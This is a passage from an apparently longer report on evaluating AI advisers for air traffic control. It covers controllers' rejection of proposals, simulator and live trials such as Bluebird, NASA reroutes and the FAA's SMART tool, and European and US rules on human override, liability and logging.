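Operators may reject proposals more often in difficult conflicts. If they do, comparing conflicts in which they rejected a proposal with conflicts they handled unaided makes the tool look worse than it is. Suppose half of all conflicts are easy and cause 10 seconds of delay, and half are hard and cause 40. The unaided average is 25 seconds. If operators reject 20% of the proposals in easy conflicts and 60% in hard ones, the average delay after a rejection is 32.5 seconds, even if the tool adds no delay.

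In a fair test, each operator handles the same conflict twice, once with the tool and once without, in random order and with the repetition disguised. MUFASA showed that rotating the traffic picture can disguise the repetition. When an operator rejects the tool's solution, researchers compare the result with that operator's unaided solution to the same conflict. The comparison should cover separation, delay, the time of the first clearance, workload and effects on nearby aircraft.

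A "no worse" standard needs a tolerance, because two runs of the same conflict never match exactly. For the head-on pair, the developers might allow an average loss of half a mile of separation. If the controller spends 15 seconds reading and rejecting a proposal before giving the 10-degree turn, separation falls by 0.35 miles, which is within the tolerance. A 30-second exchange with the system reduces separation by 0.7 miles, which exceeds it.

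A study with too few runs can miss real harm. If the difference in separation between paired runs has a standard deviation of 2 miles, researchers need about 100 pairs for a harmless tool to have an 80% chance of passing. They need more if many pairs come from the same few controllers. A finding of "no significant difference" among ten controllers is not enough, because the test has to rule out a loss larger than the tolerance.

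The baseline can also change. If controllers lose some of their skill after a year with the tool, they will do worse without it, which makes the test easier for the tool to pass. Developers should measure unaided performance before they introduce the tool and keep that result as a second baseline.

### Experiments with imperfect advice

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers with and without an aid that detected conflicts. The study simulated Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share decisions about their routes with controllers. The aid improved performance and reduced mental workload when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

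That last result is a reason for caution about undegraded performance, although it concerns a missed conflict rather than a rejected proposal. A controller who expects an alert may search less actively for conflicts, and has nothing to reject if the alert doesn't appear.

*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* reports a more favourable result for advice on solutions. Half of its 24 participants handled medium traffic and half handled heavy traffic. Each worked under four conditions:

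- without the aid;
- with a reliable aid;
- with an unreliable aid that left a short time before a secondary conflict;
- with an unreliable aid that left a longer time before the secondary conflict.

The aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual work at both traffic levels, even when it was unreliable. It did not reduce participants' situation awareness. Participants trusted the aid less when it was unreliable but depended on it just as much.

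Researchers have to measure what operators do with bad advice, because their stated trust is a poor guide to it. In this experiment, questionnaire answers would have suggested that people had become more careful, but their behaviour had not changed. Performance held up, but the same pattern could be dangerous where a flawed solution leaves less time to recover.

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) studied a resolution adviser together with a display of the traffic's vertical situation. They framed the work around the "lumberjack analogy", the idea that people who gain most from automation when it works also lose most when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. In their study, both tools improved performance and awareness for novices and professional controllers, even when the adviser was imperfect.

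The difference from the 2005 result may be due to the type of aid. A proposed solution draws the controller's attention to the aircraft involved, which gives them a chance to notice a flaw, whereas a detection aid that misses a conflict gives them no prompt to look. An aid that both finds and solves conflicts can fail in either way, so a test should include missed conflicts as well as bad solutions.

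An average over a whole session can also hide poor performance in the cases where controllers refuse a tool's advice. Suppose a tool saves 10 seconds in each of 90 conflicts where controllers accept its advice and adds 30 seconds in each of 10 where they refuse it. The tool saves 600 seconds overall but fails the test for undegraded performance, so researchers need to report the refused cases separately.

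### More traffic with a digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) measured a different benefit in LOKI, a four-year project on cooperation between people and AI. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, DLR's Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC) carries out selected tasks on its own and coordinates with the human controller on who does what. In simulations, a controller and DIRC working together managed up to 25% more traffic than the maximum workload currently defined for a sector.

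Capacity is a useful measure of joint performance because it covers the whole job, from routine calls to difficult conflicts. But "up to 25%" is the best result, not the average, and it does not show how the teams performed when the human disagreed with DIRC.

The extra traffic also makes an override harder. At 25% above its limit, a sector with a limit of 40 aircraft contains 50, and DIRC has to do at least a fifth of the work to keep the controller's share at the old maximum. If DIRC stops, or the controller takes back all its tasks, one person is responsible for 10 aircraft over the limit.

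In that situation, the tool cannot pass the test for undegraded performance, because the same operator would never have accepted 50 aircraft without it. A centre that uses such a system to raise capacity therefore needs a way to reduce traffic quickly or bring in a second controller. The simulation should include a sudden takeover at the highest traffic level, since a capacity figure from uninterrupted runs gives little information about how a takeover would go.

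LOKI also produced an assistant for pilots that recommends alternate routes and diversion airports. The pilots wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations and its limitations so that they could check the advice against their own experience. Developers could test whether this information helps pilots reject bad advice by planting flawed recommendations and measuring over-reliance.

### Grading software like a trainee controller

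Measures such as delay and capacity leave out much of what controllers mean by good work. In Project Bluebird, NATS instructors graded software agents using an adapted version of the assessment for new trainees, a method Carvell and colleagues call Machine Basic Training.

At NATS, trainees spend five months on the basic course and control about 30 practice exercises in a simulator. The researchers recreated these exercises for software and held back a separate set for the final assessment. Each agent controls three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watches and writes a report. The instructor grades four skills on a four-point scale:

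- safety;
- controlling, which includes accurate headings and well-timed climbs;
- planning;
- coordination, which here mainly means delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass. The method leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

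The researchers tested two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust each aircraft's planned path. After the first assessment, the developers revised Hawk so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. The table shows whether the assessor found each skill satisfactory.

| Agent and date of the test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
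|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon had no loss of separation in any exercise, and an assessor commented that Hawk also maintained separation throughout. Hawk still failed on safety because it gave one unsafe clearance and on six occasions did not ensure that separation would last. Counting only losses of separation would have missed these errors.

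The same would happen with the head-on pair. A 5-degree turn that leaves the aircraft 5.2 miles apart as they pass is logged as a success, but an instructor would probably mark it down because it depends on the wind. Developers who want to count good and bad proposals therefore need a stricter definition of "bad" than a loss of separation.

Such a method is useful only if graders agree with one another. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. That is far above chance, but low enough that a single instructor's grade is not very precise. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

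Hawk's improvement is encouraging, though three exercises are a small sample. The developers also read the assessors' comments on the first round before revising the agent. If the second round used the same three exercises, part of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

These tests measure agents that control alone, so nobody could reject a proposal. The method would also suit a test of joint performance. Instructors could grade recordings of the same trainees working with and without an AI adviser, not knowing which was which. They could also compare both with the agent alone, because working together gains nothing if the team plans no better than the trainee and is no safer than the agent.

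### NASA's reroutes at Houston

In live use, the consequences, interruptions and pressures are real, but evaluators cannot repeat the same conditions.

NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* describes a system that looks for departing flights that would benefit from another route in bad weather. Airlines and air traffic control previously negotiated such changes by voice, one flight at a time. The system shows both sides the same options and carries their messages. NASA, the FAA and three large airlines tried it in live operations around Dallas and Houston over four years.

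At Houston, the system identified 3,870 candidates for a reroute in fiscal 2025, and airlines approved 62%. This sample is far larger than that of any of the simulator studies. NASA also reports that each rerouted flight saved close to an hour of delay in total across all flights in the area. This total can be much larger than the rerouted flight's own saving, because when an aircraft leaves a queue, every aircraft behind it moves up.

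If 62% applies to all the candidates, airlines approved about 2,400. At an hour each, they would have saved 2,400 hours in Houston alone. Yet NASA expects the system to save only about 1,800 hours a year across the ten largest U.S. terminal areas. These figures are consistent only if a small share of the approved routes led to a reroute, or if the typical saving is much less than an hour.

The first explanation is likely, because air traffic control also has to agree to a route the airline has approved, and the queue may shrink before it does. The 62% therefore measures the airlines' interest in the routes. The number of flights that flew them would be a better measure of the benefit. The approval rate also does not show whether the airlines were right to refuse the other 38%. Comparing those flights' actual delays with the delays the system predicted would help to answer that.

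### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reports that Alaska Airlines began using Flyways, an AI tool made by Air Space Intelligence, in 2021. Flyways predicts traffic, wind and weather along a flight and suggests routes to the dispatcher, who can try different ideas and chooses the route.

Dispatchers were sceptical at first. A manager at the airline said it took some time to convince them that Flyways was an aid and would not make strange decisions for them, and that they accepted it when they saw results. Five years of use show that dispatchers can work with such a tool, but not how often they follow its suggestions or how well they spot its mistakes.

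Alaska says that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. These figures are hard to reconcile. An A320 that burns 40 kilograms a minute uses almost 800 gallons an hour. At that rate, a million gallons would last only about 1,300 hours. The hours may cover several years or include something other than flying time. Either way, a reader can't use these figures to calculate the benefit of a typical suggestion.

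Measuring such savings also requires a baseline. If the airline compares the chosen route with the one it filed, the difference may include improvements the dispatcher would have found anyway. It would be fairer to compare the flight with similar ones that dispatchers planned without Flyways.

### The FAA's SMART tool

Air Space Intelligence also builds SMART for the FAA under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer alongside existing systems. SMART predicts congestion from airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other data, and recommends routes and departure times. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

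SMART's recommendations pass through several people. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that handle the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Airlines can then accept or refuse the reroute, according to *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

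The FAA started using SMART for the three main Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026 and announced its expansion to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. By then, according to the agency, 180 flights had taken a new route with SMART's help, and each had on average flown 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four reroutes a day over 50 days, with a total saving of 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons of fuel. These savings are modest, but the trial could still be informative.

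Accounts differ on where those flights were. Pope places them in the Washington area. The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* describes nearly 180 flights across the country, after SMART had reached centres in Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville. The second account is more likely, because Delta counted 29 of its flights that accepted SMART reroutes in Atlanta on 4 November alone. They would be about a sixth of the 180, so the national average may depend heavily on a few days of bad weather.

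Delta also supplied the only acceptance rate for SMART so far. Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. This is high, but it covers one area and apparently one day, when many of the recommendations probably concerned the same weather. It is also the rate for only one of the stages at which people can refuse. If the specialists, the command centre, the facilities and the airlines each accepted 86% of the recommendations that reached them, about 55% of the original recommendations would lead to a reroute.

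Individual successes are even weaker evidence. The Department of Transportation told The Dallas Morning News that a cargo flight from Tampa arrived 12 minutes early after controllers accepted a SMART route. Airlines often add spare time to their schedules, so the route may not have saved 12 minutes. The department did not give the flight's date or operator, so outsiders cannot check when it would have arrived on its original route.

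### Objections to the rollout

On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. The lawmakers also said that some frontline staff had only a few days' notice of the launch and others had none, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

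Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate SMART and a related traffic-flow system. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that the lawmakers want to know whether the FAA has set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability, and whether it monitors them continuously. They also fear that SMART could invent safety-critical information or interfere with controllers' decisions.

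Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied to the criticism by calling SMART "dumb AI" and stressing that controllers remain in charge. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive similarly says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that traffic managers decide whether to take a recommendation. These statements address the fear that software will direct aircraft by itself, but not the question about performance, because the eager team in the first table also made every decision itself and lost 75 minutes.

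The people who receive the advice had little part in evaluating it. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said in September it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and could not judge its effect on the workforce. A representative of the dispatchers' union told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it was too early to know the tool's impact.

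After the national expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. They called SMART "a largely untested system" and asked for the data behind its validation by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They also asked how air traffic control would continue if SMART failed. That question is close to the test for undegraded performance, because managers who depend on SMART's forecasts may handle storms worse without them.

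The letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop that lasted almost five hours on 13 November, three days after the expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. KIOS's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that a contractor's attempt to install communications equipment on a faulty line flooded the network with signals. A comparison of national delays before and after the expansion still has to exclude 13 November and the recovery from the ground stop.

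FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* notes that the tool's expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Bedford said airlines and others had asked to try it on more routes. When a member asked which benchmarks showed SMART was ready, Bedford mentioned an embedded safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmark.

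Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Washington's Reagan airport to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes. The FAA could test this by running SMART on the data available before the storm and having traffic managers plan with and without its advice. Until it does, the example shows a need for better forecasts but doesn't show that SMART would have helped.

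### What the SMART figures leave out

The FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026). Infobae also cites the magazine *Airways*, which pointed out that the announcement did not say how often facilities accepted the recommendations. The most useful missing figures are these:

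| Missing figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Recommendations made, changed, refused and expired at each stage | Where advice is lost, and whether people refuse it or simply run out of time |
| Predicted and actual saving for each accepted reroute | How many accepted recommendations made a flight slower |
| Results for flights whose reroute someone refused | Under-reliance, and whether a refusal left the flight worse off |
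| Extra traffic and calls in the sectors that received rerouted flights | Whether one facility's saving became another's workload |
| The same figures for calm and stormy days | Whether the benefit depends on a few unusual days |

An average saving of 10 minutes can hide a few serious mistakes. For example, if 175 of the 180 flights saved 12 minutes each and the other five lost an hour each, the average would still be 10. An analyst would want to know what those five had in common.

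The FAA could measure the benefit directly with a randomised trial. For reroutes that only improve efficiency, SMART would compute a recommendation every time but show it in a randomly chosen half of cases. Traffic managers would handle the rest as they did before September. If flight times vary with a standard deviation of 20 minutes around what the FAA would expect, a saving of 10 minutes should be detectable with about 125 flights, which is fewer than the FAA had by early November.

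Randomly selecting single flights would miss the effect on other aircraft, because a flight that leaves a queue also helps those behind it. The FAA could instead switch the recommendations on and off for periods of several hours in each region and compare total delay. That would take longer, since storms differ and each period counts as only one observation. It would also measure how well traffic managers work without the tool, a baseline missing from the live figures for SMART, Flyways and NASA's reroutes.

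## Regulation and proof of compliance

To get approval for an AI adviser, a provider needs evidence of how well controllers and the adviser perform together, but as of December 2026 the European rules that would specify this evidence are still proposals. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which is not specific to AI, already requires air traffic service providers to assess the safety of any change to their systems before using it, including the addition of an AI adviser.

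### Which texts are binding

HF-05 comes from Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, which EASA describes as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. HF-05 can still become binding on an individual applicant if EASA brings the material into a certification project through a Certification Review Item, which records what that applicant must meet. The UK CAA has consulted on a special condition for machine-learning systems that describes EASA's framework.

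The general rules will come from an EASA rulemaking task, set out in the terms of reference *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The task starts from Issue 2, which includes HF-05. EASA intends to amend the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences, among others.

| Text | Dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Binding law, but it reaches air traffic through aviation rules |
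| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI | 10 November 2025, comments until 10 February 2026 | Proposal |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026, comments until 12 August 2026 | Draft guidance |
| Second proposal, for individual fields of aviation | Planned for 2026 | Missing from EASA's list of recent work in September 2026 |

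The second proposal matters most for a control centre because it will link the general specifications to existing aviation regulations, EASA told the training magazine Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*). Until then, a provider can see what EASA wants from AI in general but not which air traffic rule will require it.

The newer texts preserve the operator's power to override. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 3, the human can override a Level 2 system at any moment. The most automated level has no human to override the system, and Issue 3 introduces "delegated oversight", in which a separate system takes over monitoring.

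It is less clear whether EASA has kept, changed or dropped the duty to propose alternatives (HF-05), because neither its announcement of Issue 3 nor its summary of NPA 2025-07 mentions the objective. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone pilots, lists explanations, shared awareness of the situation, flexible division of tasks and error management under the proposed specification on human-centred design. These are closely related to HF-05, but the list does not include a duty to argue for a better solution or to act on a refusal. This is weak evidence that EASA dropped HF-05, since a short summary can easily leave out an objective. Developers can work from the wording in Issue 2 for now, but should not assume that the final rules will repeat it.

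HF-05 may also not formally apply for a long time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect Level 2 systems to be approved before 2035. If so, the first approved advisers will be Level 1 systems, which EASA did not write HF-05 for.

### How the AI Act reaches a control centre

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

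These duties apply to air traffic indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA drafts those rules, and providers have to follow the binding ones only once the Commission has adopted them. The wording "take into account" also allows the Commission to adapt a requirement to aviation, where the power to reverse an output is limited.

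The term "safety component" limits the effect further. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines it as a component that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A conflict adviser probably qualifies, since a bad heading can bring two aircraft dangerously close. A tool that suggests fuel-saving routes to a dispatcher the day before a flight may not qualify.

Article 14 lets the controller disregard an output, while the corollary to HF-05 concerns what the system does next. If EASA dropped the corollary and kept only the right to override, the rules would protect the controller's authority but not the aircraft after an override.

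### The American position

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, although a separate office within the agency oversees the air traffic service. When the FAA buys a tool for its own staff, no outside provider has to submit a compliance case, whereas one would in Europe. The FAA could therefore expand SMART nationally while still validating it.

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, and *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites human factors guidance from 2025 for AI in FAA systems. Neither the roadmap, which is a plan of work, nor the guidance has the force of a regulation. The firmest American rule on refusal, which is much older and unrelated to AI, gives the pilot in command final authority over the operation of the aircraft.

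### What an applicant would have to show

EASA has published no test for HF-05, but a research method is a starting point. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe an assessment cycle for highly automated air traffic systems. Assessors set criteria, describe the people and equipment involved, and list everything that can vary, from normal reaction times to system failures. They then build critical scenarios from these variations and assess each one for safety, human factors, liability and other concerns. The method still needs trials on more use cases, but its emphasis on scenarios suits HF-05 because a refusal can be right or wrong depending on the situation.

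For the head-on pair, a basic set of scenarios might look like this:

| Scenario | Example | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is right | The controller plans a 10-degree turn. The system proposes a descent, although the next sector has reserved the lower level by phone | Controllers refuse the descent, and the system adopts the turn |
| The system is right | The controller plans a 5-degree turn and the system proposes 10 degrees | Controllers usually change their plan, and those who don't get a warning in time |
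| Both are wrong | The controller plans 5 degrees and the system proposes 7, but the crosswind differs from the forecast by 20 knots | The system withdraws its proposal and warns while another solution is still possible |
| Rejection under high workload | The controller refuses a descent while other crews are calling | The refusal takes one action, and neither the planned turn nor other traffic suffers |
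| Loss of the tool | The system fails just after a refusal | The controller notices and finishes the job without it |

The first scenario works only if the simulation gives controllers a fact that the system lacks. Without such facts, the system would be right in almost every disagreement, and controllers would get better results by obeying it.

In the third scenario, the two turns would leave about 2.7 and 4.8 miles between the aircraft. After one minute, the turning aircraft is already a third of a mile from its predicted track, so the error is visible early. The applicant should also test a version in which the controller and the system choose the same flawed turn. HF-05 would not trigger a proposal in that case because the two solutions match, so the conflict alert has to catch the error.

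The provider needs at least three tests for loss of the tool, one for each condition in HF-06, EASA's objective for abnormal situations. EASA wants a system to recognise whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output, or depends on unreliable information. The last two are more dangerous for a controller because the screen may look normal. The provider should run these tests, like a test of a sudden takeover, at the highest traffic level it plans to allow.

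The applicant also has to check the reasons shown on the display. Another objective in Issue 2, EXP-17, requires a valid explanation for each relevant output. If the display shows that a turn fails with a crosswind error of 2 knots, the calculation has to support that figure. An inaccurate reason can mislead a controller even when the proposed turn is safe.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that the system mishandles fewer than one rejection in 1,000, the applicant needs about 3,000 rejections without a failure. At 20 rejections an hour, that would take 150 hours with controllers. Software can generate the rejections and test whether the system adopts the new plan, keeps its alerts running and withholds the old proposal. Controllers can then spend their time on what software cannot test, such as whether a rejection distracts them from other aircraft.

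According to mefby, Issue 3 allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside real traffic to gather data. These could show how often the system disagrees with controllers, but if controllers don't see its proposals, the data can't show what happens after they reject one.

Evidence about controllers may affect whether the specifications cover the system. 120magl reports that NPA 2025-07 excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. An applicant would want to argue that a dangerous proposal does not lead directly to a collision because the controller would reject it. To support that argument, the applicant would need measurements of how much controllers over-rely on the system, not just a general statement that the controller remains in charge.

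Under EASA's approach, an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output without that check. MUFASA's controllers took 4.4 seconds on average to accept a familiar solution, which may be enough time to notice an obvious mistake but is hardly enough to check a trajectory fully and independently against all other traffic.

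Finally, the applicant has to keep records that let an investigator reconstruct each disagreement. These should include:

- the proposal and argument as they appeared on the screen, with the time left to act;
- the operator's plan as the system understood it;
- the traffic, wind data and software version behind the calculation;
- the operator's response and the clearances that followed;
- the alerts that were active after a rejection, and what the aircraft did.

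Storing only the calculated solution would not prove that the controller saw it, because another window may have covered it or it may have expired before the controller looked.

### What pilots and controllers want

In their December 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, and the international pilots' federation IFALPA demand that AI "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The display should show how the system selected the options and its confidence in them. The pilot should choose which option to take, if any, and start the action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that acts on AI output.

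A month earlier, IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of & Authority Over Systems Affecting Flight Path & Energy* (2025) had called for crews to be able to override or disengage such systems instantly. Instant disengagement is reasonable for a system that only gives advice, but one that manoeuvres the aircraft automatically would also need a safe way to break off the manoeuvre.

HF-05 fits the pilots' position fairly well, since the operator can refuse and the reasons are available. But EASA wrote it for Level 2B, where the operator has only partial authority, and this conflicts with the pilots' position. ECA told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. A Level 1B adviser that proposes alternatives with reasons and accepts refusals would avoid this dispute.

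The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, has a similar policy. Under the policy in its paper *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), AI should only support controllers' decisions and must not replace them. Controllers should also be able to manage their area safely if the tools fail. Taken literally, this second requirement rules out using an AI adviser to raise traffic above what one controller can handle without it.

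IFATCA cites the corollary to HF-05 and argues that developers cannot meet such objectives without controllers. It reports that controllers often join a project only at the simulator stage, after others have decided what the tool is for. That is too late for HF-05, because controllers' reasons for refusing solutions determine what data the system needs.

### Who answers for the outcome

Suppose the controller refuses the 10-degree turn and keeps to 5 degrees, the crosswind is 8 knots off the forecast, and the aircraft pass 4.2 miles apart. The rejected proposal was right, but a fair judgement of the refusal depends on what the controller could see at the time, even if the refusal looks like the cause afterwards. It was an ordinary choice between two workable turns if the display gave only a heading, but it is much harder to defend if the display also warned that a 2-knot crosswind error would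 break the separation minimum.

Displaying a good argument for a proposal helps the controller but also shifts responsibility towards them. This gives developers a reason to add warnings to protect themselves. Ten caveats might satisfy a lawyer, but a controller with 15 seconds could not read them, so an investigator should ask whether the controller had time to use the information as well as whether it was displayed.

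When a controller accepts a proposal that proves wrong, responsibility may extend beyond the controller to the provider that introduced the tool and vouched for its safety, and to a supplier that may have written the algorithm. IFATCA notes that current law has models for personal fault, organisational liability and faulty design, but does not deal with the interaction between people and automation. IFATCA wants controllers' responsibility to shrink as automation increases and their ability to intervene falls.

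That principle is sensible, but EASA's levels are a poor measure of the ability to intervene. A Level 1B controller formally has full authority, but has no practical way to detect an error in a proposal based on a faulty wind forecast that nobody in the room can check. The provider and the developer should bear most of the responsibility for such a failure. A controller would bear more responsibility for ignoring a visible third aircraft.

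Uneven blame can also make traffic less safe. Suppose a controller's own plan would lose separation in 1 of 10,000 conflicts and the system's proposal in 2 of 10,000, but a mistake brings three units of blame after a refusal and one after an acceptance. Over 10,000 conflicts, the expected blame is 3 units for the safer plan and 2 for the riskier one, so a controller who wanted to avoid blame would accept the proposal. ECA and IFALPA warn that unclear liability may lead to this kind of behaviour.

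Declining to use the tool at all raises the same problem. IFATCA asks what liability a controller would carry for declining, and argues that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until someone has settled the question. A provider could settle part of it in advance by stating that controllers need not justify a refusal and that a refusal is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

### Whether logs may count against staff

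The records that prove compliance could also be used to discipline controllers. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to keep traceable records for oversight, investigations and safety improvement. ECA and IFALPA also want it to be possible to reliably reconstruct what the operator saw, but they oppose any use of the data in criminal or administrative proceedings against individuals. They want its use to require staff's collective consent, and they want strict limits on data from eye tracking or heart-rate monitors.

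Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 protects staff who report a safety occurrence, or whom a report mentions, from penalties by their employer, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. A rejection log is recorded automatically, whether or not anyone files a report, so this protection probably does not cover all of it. An employer can promise not to use the log for discipline, but a court could still order its release. The complete ban that the pilots want would need legislation.

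Within those limits, a provider can set access to the records according to their use. Safety investigators would have access to the full record of an incident, developers would receive rejections without controllers' names, and managers would see only totals for the whole centre. Removing names protects controllers little in a small centre, where the sector and time identify them, so the provider also needs a rule against using individual rejection rates in appraisals.

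Without such a rule, the log would soon become less accurate. Controllers who feared that a refusal would count against them could let a proposal expire, much as staff in the American Airlines trial usually clicked "Cancel" instead of "Reject".
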